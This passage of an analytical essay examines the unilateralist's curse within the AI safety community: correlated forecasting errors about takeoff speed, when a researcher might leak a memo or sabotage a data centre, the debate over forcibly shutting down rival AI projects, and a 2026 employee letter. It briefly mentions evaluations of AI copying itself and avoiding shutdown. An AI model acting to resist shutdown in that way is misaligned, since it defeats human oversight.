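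In log odds, the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics', and the sceptics' moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's. If the two groups had agreed about A, τ² and c, the weights they gave each other would have added up to 100%, because each group's weight is whatever remains after the other's. The actual movements add up to 8%. Medians are a crude measure, and the participants were asked to understand their disagreement, not to compromise. But under the model, the two groups cannot both have been right to give the other's judgment so little weight.

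Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they calculated that the answer would on average narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. A useful question can have a modest effect when the answer that would change a forecast most is unlikely. For example, if someone puts the risk at 25%, a discovery with a one-in-five chance of happening might lower this to 6.2%. Its absence would then raise the forecast to 29.7%, a change of less than five points.

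Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information rather than just follow their peers. Either way, members who watch the same peers are likely to change their views together, which makes their errors more correlated if those peers are wrong.

The study had no direct question about takeoff speed, but two of its questions together come close. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and to doubt theoretical arguments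 with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others.

The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once they all know one another's conclusions. Bostrom and colleagues mention this as a possible way out of the unilateralist's curse, but note that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. The two groups' different starting points suggest that the assumption fails here.

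Small shifts in belief also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Should insiders discount outsiders?

Insiders have some good reasons to discount superforecasters, all of which amount to claims that τ² is large. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one participant in the study pointed out that superforecasters had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. Several members of the concerned group had records at least as good on such questions. Forecasting takeoff may also require technical knowledge that a generalist cannot acquire in 80 hours.

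But insiders can easily slip into judging outsiders' competence by whether they agree with the community. Suppose the community overestimates the chance of a fast takeoff by one unit, while outsiders' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If insiders take seriously only outsiders whose estimates are within half a unit of their own, about 24% qualify. These outsiders overestimate the chance by 0.92 units on average, so their estimates seem to closely confirm the community's. Insiders could avoid this by choosing tests that do not depend on what outsiders conclude about takeoff, such as their forecasting record on short-term AI questions or their ability to explain the case for a fast takeoff in a way its supporters accept.

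Another commenter, a superforecaster, argued that insiders should worry if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unpersuaded. He added that the insiders had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. The participant replied that Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen these people for their scepticism. The superforecaster answered that selection had been much less one-sided in the 2022 tournament, where further discussion had not persuaded the superforecasters either.

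The value of this evidence depends on how much more likely outsiders are to remain unconvinced if the argument is bad than if it is sound. Suppose an insider gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and typical outsiders would remain unconvinced 60% of the time if it is sound and 90% of the time if it is bad. Their scepticism should lower the insider's probability to 40%. If people chosen for their scepticism would remain unconvinced 85% and 95% of the time, the probability should fall only to 47%.

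Another comment gave an innocent explanation for the insiders' long arguments. Sceptics can point out that nothing like superintelligence has ever appeared, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. The superforecaster accepted this but thought the insiders still had a problem, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That seems right, though part of the case for a fast takeoff now rests on measurements of how much AI speeds up research, which outsiders can examine without accepting a long chain of theory.

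### Which outsiders would help most?

Superforecasters have few social ties to the AI safety community, but many who have studied AI risk learned about it from the community's essays and experts. The error they are most likely to make independently of the community is relying too much on how slowly the world has usually changed.

Economists who study growth know a great deal about how research turns into progress, but their views are less independent of the AI safety community's than they appear. The community's takeoff models borrow from economics the idea that discoveries become harder to find. If that idea describes AI research poorly, economists and the community may misjudge takeoff in the same way. Economists who instead extrapolate past growth are likely to share the superforecasters' errors, so consulting them and the superforecasters may provide little more than one independent opinion.

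Machine-learning researchers outside AI safety probably understand the technology best. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics took explosive growth less seriously than researchers at leading companies did, so academics may be a better check on the companies' assumptions. But they follow the same results as the companies' researchers. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30%. That change may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it also shows how one event can change views across a whole profession at once.

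The best-known alternative to the community's picture comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages through which AI affects society. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations and habits adapt. Each stage takes time. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on feedback from real-world use, so a laboratory cannot speed it up alone.

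*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects fast takeoff but says that self-improving AI is not the main point of disagreement. It argues that the most important limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. It also said in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself in this way. METR later estimated that AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7, which makes that judgment look less secure but does not refute the argument about external limits.

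The critical post *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI is not continuous with past technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. This is a serious objection to using electricity as a guide to takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is most informative about how quickly AI will change the economy. Evidence about how slowly farmers or hospitals adopt new tools is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

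Before weighting people's views, it helps to find out what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An outsider who says that takeoff will be slow may mean only that the economy will take decades to adapt. Averaging that answer with a forecast about AI's abilities would combine answers to two different questions.

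Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and that of *AI 2027* as rival worldviews and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". It therefore makes more sense to assign a probability to each side's forecast of how long takeoff will last than to average the two. If one side expects six months and the other thirty years, weights of 70% and 30% mean a 70% chance of about six months and a 30% chance of about thirty years. Averaging the forecasts with those weights would give about nine years, which neither side expects.

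### Broad forecasts and deference

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case about timelines. He argued that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, since that would mean thinking it very unlikely that others see the matter more clearly. Many of those people also come from different fields and have evidence that no single person can judge well.

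Ord also observed that prominent forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval that ran from three years to a hundred.

One reader agreed that forecasts should be broad but did not think deferring to other experts made much difference. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account made the forecast slightly wider and its median somewhat later, but also raised the chance of very early dates. The reader usually stated figures closer to their unadjusted view to avoid a cascade of deference.

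Anyone who combines public forecasts needs to know whether each one is an independent impression or already gives weight to other people's views. If insiders have already given outsiders 20% of the weight, and someone else then gives outsiders another 20%, the outsiders' total share becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. If insiders report only their independent impressions, the share stays at 20%. Most public forecasts aren't labeled as one or the other.

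The same reader thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because work aimed at them has more leverage. This can be a good reason for choosing a research project, and a whole community can divide its effort between early and late scenarios. But someone with a confidential memo must either leak it or not. In the earlier example, the values assigned to leaking already account for the greater importance of a fast takeoff. A researcher who also raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 40% because it matters more counts its importance twice, and leaks a memo that should have stayed confidential.

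## What should someone check before taking a drastic step?

A researcher who is thinking of leaking a memo can allow for the possibility that they are unusually optimistic, ask what a majority would decide, or talk it over with colleagues. These remedies work well when people err independently but help much less when people share an error, and none of them corrects a mistake that everyone in the conversation has made.

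### Allowing for one's own optimism

Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who could take a step alone to judge it as though everyone else in the group opposed it, much as sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids. If people's errors are independent, this means acting only when one's estimate of the step's value is above 0.54 if two people could take it, or above 1 if four could.

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best threshold T for two actors solves

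T = 2k × φ(kT) / Φ(kT), where k = √((1 − ρ) / (2(3 + ρ)))

and φ is the standard normal density. The table gives the solutions, along with the corresponding figures for four actors.

| Best threshold for acting | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actors | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four actors | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0 |

The threshold falls because the most optimistic judge's own error tends to be smaller when everyone thinks alike. Among five people with independent errors, the most optimistic person's own error averages about 1.16. That average falls to 0.82 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.37 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 all five have the same estimate, so nobody is the most optimistic and nobody needs to correct for it.

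Moving toward the group's average doesn't remove an error that the whole group shares. In the earlier example, five researchers read the same essay and ended up with probabilities of fast takeoff between 29% and 41%. The one at 41% may notice that the others are lower and come down to the average of 35%. That is still above the break-even point of 29%, so the researcher still sends the memo to the newspaper. The essay added 15 points to everyone's estimate, and the researchers can't detect that by comparing their estimates with each other.

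Suppose four actors use the threshold of 1 for a step whose true value is −1. The chance that at least one of them wrongly takes it is 8.8%, compared with 49.9% without the threshold. If all four overrate the step by one unit, the chance is 49.9% even with the threshold.

The LessWrong argument that rational actors largely escape the curse has the same weakness. It says that a researcher deciding whether to publish a risky paper should treat the others' silence as a warning. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever their evidence, so silence is no longer evidence of risk. The stable solution is for researchers with a favourable signal to publish only some of the time. With fifteen researchers whose signals are each right 75% of the time, that probability is about 15%. The next table shows how often somebody publishes a harmful paper.

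| Fifteen researchers | Always publish on a favourable signal | Publish 15% of the time on a favourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate signal | 98.7% | 43% |
| All have the same signal | 25% | 23% |

The cautious rule more than halves the risk when the signals are separate. When all fifteen rely on the same misleading signal, at least one will probably publish, even if each has a 15% chance of doing so.

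### Votes and discussions

A vote cancels out individual errors but not an error the voters share, so even a very large majority can approve a harmful step. Often nobody can hold a vote anyway, because people who might leak a memo, for example, do not announce themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person could instead imagine the vote, and act only if they think most of those able to take the step would support it. They expect this to help somewhat even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, provided that those most eager to act realise they are more optimistic about the step than most.

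People in a close-knit community may find it hard to tell how many of their colleagues share their views. Researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI soon. Someone who makes that mistake could wrongly conclude that most colleagues favour urgent action.

Discussion helps when people exchange evidence. If a colleague knows that the alarming log entries in a memo came from a routine test, everyone's estimate improves once they hear it. Exchanging conclusions can make the group less accurate. Suppose five people have independent errors of variance 1, and four of them move their estimates halfway towards the first speaker's. The variance of the group's average error doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 because everyone now shares part of the first speaker's error. Their average is then only as accurate as that of 2.5 independent judges.

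### Who should get a say?

A vote among the people able to take a step may be biased towards it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take the step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never prepared. Suppose 40 of 100 engineers support building a tool that could disable rivals' data centres, and 60 oppose it. If 30 supporters and 10 opponents join the project, those able to use the tool will support it by three to one, although most of the 100 engineers opposed it.

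In AI safety, most people able to act chose to work close to the technology. Anyone in a position to found a new laboratory has usually already decided that a careful group should build advanced AI, and so may be too willing to go ahead. By contrast, employees who see a worrying memo may be too reluctant to leak it, because they were willing to join the company, while the people who trusted it least work elsewhere.

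Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote on a drastic step. They consider extending the vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it would affect, but they also see a case for leaving some people out. For example, if a laboratory intends to ignore the result of a vote on a pause, it seems unfair to let that laboratory's vote influence what the others do.

Consulting more people helps catch a shared error mainly when they rely on different sources. A thousand more readers of the same essays would add almost nothing, while one competent outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs could deserve more than a third of the weight in the combined judgment. Several AI systems are a poor substitute for such a person. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after accounting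 for the agreement expected from their accuracy.

People can make a drastic step look widely supported or unilateral by choosing whose opinions to count. If a leak has the support of eight of the ten people on a safety team, a fifth of the company and most of the public, its supporters can count the team or the public, and its opponents can count the company. Bostrom and colleagues use this freedom when they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, but many outsiders might have voted for it, so a wider electorate could justify it. That may be the right verdict on Ellsberg, but anyone who picks the voters after deciding on the answer can justify any leak in the same way. It is safer to decide whose opinion matters before finding out what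 they think, and to be suspicious of a step that only one choice of electorate would approve.

Secrecy makes outside opinions harder to get, since asking for advice about a confidential memo may amount to leaking it. A researcher can still ask someone who knows nothing about the memo whether an employee with that kind of evidence should go to a newspaper, a regulator or the company's board, and what would probably happen next. Only someone with authorised access, such as a board member or an external evaluator, can judge the evidence itself. Access doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the committee in *AI 2027* that votes to keep using Agent-4 has it.

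### When acting alone is right

A LessWrong post defending unilateral action argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere, and that people who want to prevent an action should point to the specific harm it would do. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

The model assumes that everyone is trying to promote the common good, so it doesn't apply to many such cases. Tubman's opponents, for example, were not trying to do that. The assumption fits the AI safety community much better, because most of its members want to prevent the same disasters and disagree mainly about how. The defence is still right that caution has drawbacks, and that a vague appeal to the curse is a poor reason to stop someone.

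Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why people can often ignore the curse. A scientist whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on, even if the search also suggests possible side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch that kind of mistake. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, because society gains from the few that succeed.

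Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, which he expects with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on models, and he argues that different models will lead actors to very different views. In AI safety, many people use similar models of takeoff, so they may also make the same mistake together.

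His argument suggests asking who could still catch a mistake. A researcher who takes a memo to a regulator is like the scientist who passes the drug on, because the regulator can investigate before acting. Someone who publishes the design of a dangerous system, or sabotages a data centre, leaves nobody able to investigate first.

### Checks that can find a shared error

The easiest precaution is for people to write down their own estimates and reasons before discussing them. In the example of the five colleagues, this would preserve the average from before the meeting, which was more accurate. But if all five had already read the same essay, their written estimates would still contain its mistakes.

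They can find some of this overlap by also noting who they trust on the question, as Clarke asked forum users to do for timelines. Suppose four of ten colleagues say they follow Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts and three others say they follow METR's measurements. Kokotajlo's forecasts also draw on METR's data, so an error in those measurements could affect all seven.

The next task is to trace the most important claims back to whoever first had evidence for them. Tracing the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories would have led to one man, Curveball. Enke and Zimmermann's experiments give some reason to think that tracing helps, because people's estimates changed considerably once the researchers drew their attention to the overlap between messages. But those participants could see how the messages fitted together, whereas in a real community it may take days of asking around to find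 out where a claim started.

Someone who has done all this should also ask whether the step would still be good if takeoff were slow. The next table uses the earlier values for leaking a memo and adds illustrative values for two other steps. The last column shows what happens if the true probability of a fast takeoff is 15 points lower than the researcher thinks.

| Step | Value if takeoff is fast | Value if it is slow | Break-even probability | Expected value at 35% | Expected value at 20% |
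|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the memo to a regulator | +6 | −0.5 | 8% | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Leak the memo to a newspaper | +10 | −4 | 29% | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Sabotage the company's data centre | +10 | −40 | 80% | −22.5 | −30 |

Reporting the memo is worthwhile at either probability. The case for leaking it depends on a margin of about six percentage points, which a shared error could easily exceed. The threshold for leaking is also higher when a researcher could go to a regulator instead. Leaking is then the better choice only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 47%. If the regulator has already ignored one warning, the first row no longer applies and the case for leaking is stronger.

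Ellsberg's decision would have done well on this check. The Pentagon Papers described what the government had already done and believed, so the value of publishing them did not depend on a disputed forecast. Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 depended much more on such a forecast. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. If he had been sure that Germany would not build a bomb, he would have had little reason to tell them.

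Outside review can find errors that the other checks miss, but the reviewers need both access and independence. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq had enough of both to contradict the American estimate before the invasion. Armstrong describes weaker review of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics warned that a virus could escape, the researchers pointed to internal reviews and reviews by scientists with similar priorities. Such reviewers can spot a careless procedure but are less likely to question whether anyone should do the research at all.

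These checks can delay a step that really is urgent. They matter most for irreversible steps. A researcher considering one can ask how much the danger would grow in the two days it takes to reach an outsider by phone.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act, the forcible shutdown of all rival AI projects. He thought that, at best, there would be three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. After that, so many would have it that one of them would destroy the world, unless somebody had used that time to prevent it. His stand-in for such an act was building tiny machines to melt all the specialised chips on which AI runs. He said he did not plan to do this and had a different act in mind, which would be easier to do safely but just as far outside normal politics.

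In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group to build AGI must stop the others by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

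Critch also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Other companies will hear of it from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to get ahead. The company itself will attract people who are hostile to the rest of the world, and will struggle to restrain them once it has a powerful system. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning and building them.

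The strongest reply came from a commenter who said that supporters of pivotal acts had considered persuading outsiders but expected it to fail. The commenter argued that telling a worried laboratory that the problem is the UN's job doesn't help if the laboratory can't make the UN care. Since then, governments have become more willing to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. Restricting the release of a few American models is much easier than controlling AI development worldwide, but these interventions fit Critch's prediction that demonstrated capabilities would change outsiders' minds.

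Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions could together achieve what others hope to achieve with one act. One of his examples is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in a comment on the post who would control this network and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. The question is fair because a forceful plan is still forceful when many institutions carry it out.

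Another commenter thought the disagreement came from people's priors. Many LessWrong users, in this view, start out expecting sharp turns rather than gradual change through many small acts, and then mostly find arguments that support that expectation. A defender of pivotal acts replied that the case for a fast takeoff rests on the specific claim that AGI will involve kinds of thinking current systems lack, not on a general belief in sudden jumps. The defender may be right about the argument even if the commenter is right about how people came to find it convincing. But if the members of a group started with the same prior and looked for arguments in the same places, their agreement is little more evidence than one member's conclusion would be.

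The check about slow takeoff counts especially against pivotal acts. If takeoff lasted several years, weaker systems would alarm governments before anyone had AGI, so force would be less necessary. Rivals would also be close behind, which would make them harder to disable. Suppose an attempt is worth +10 if governments have no time to respond and −30 if they do. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the probability that they have no time exceeds 75%. If the intention to make the attempt also does 2 units of harm in either case, by frightening rivals, the threshold rises to 80%. Three laboratories that shared a mistaken estimate of 85% would all plan an attempt, and each would have good reason to fear the other two.

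A defender of pivotal acts also warned against treating the subject as unmentionable, because people who had never discussed such an act openly would have to improvise if one ever proved necessary. This is a good reason to debate pivotal acts, but not a reason for a laboratory to prepare one in secret. Open debate also gives outsiders a chance to find the flaws.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed for a controlled slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. OpenAI and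 Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

Joint action of this kind avoids the risk that one overly optimistic actor will go ahead alone, but any one company could spoil a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among developers that a slowdown might become necessary but that no laboratory could risk going first. The more companies there are, the more likely one of them will wrongly reject a beneficial pause. An agreement that binds all of them would reduce that risk.

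American microbiologists set an encouraging precedent in 1974 when they agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced safety guidelines. They were a much smaller group than today's AI developers and had far less money at stake. They also chose a step that would be easy to reverse if their alarm proved mistaken.

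The number of signatures is weak evidence about takeoff. akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026), saved on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. If errors about takeoff had a correlation of 0.6 within a company and 0.1 between companies, all 1,134 people would count as about 3.7 independent judges. Two signatories also commented that many experts or researchers consider runaway self-improvement plausible within a few years. If some of those experts also signed, a reader who adds the comments to the signatures will count their opinions twice.

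The signatories endorsed a policy, not a forecast. In their comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, yet signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. Mowshowitz concludes from the letter that many employees expect rapid acceleration and are terrified of it. Some clearly are, but he also praises the wording for allowing people to sign without taking a particular view of the risks. That wording makes the signatures a poor guide to what the signatories expect.

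An earlier letter shows how misleading signatures can be. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec contacted 143 of the early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". This was a small student project without peer review, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more likely to reply. The replies are still enough to show that people can sign the same letter with different beliefs and aims.

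The signatures are better evidence about cooperation than about takeoff. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make it common knowledge that companies may need a way to coordinate. A manager who sees hundreds of names from rival companies learns that people there might support a proposal to slow down together, even if they are wrong about takeoff.

The request would also be fairly reasonable if takeoff turned out to be slow, because governments could leave the tools unused. It still carries some risk. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, signed despite his concern that many slowdown proposals would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Using the tools would be a much bigger step, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what a country could lose by halting frontier AI unnecessarily,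 including economic, scientific and medical benefits and its position relative to countries that carried on. Governments would have to make that decision, and they could first consult people whose views on takeoff don't come from the AI companies.
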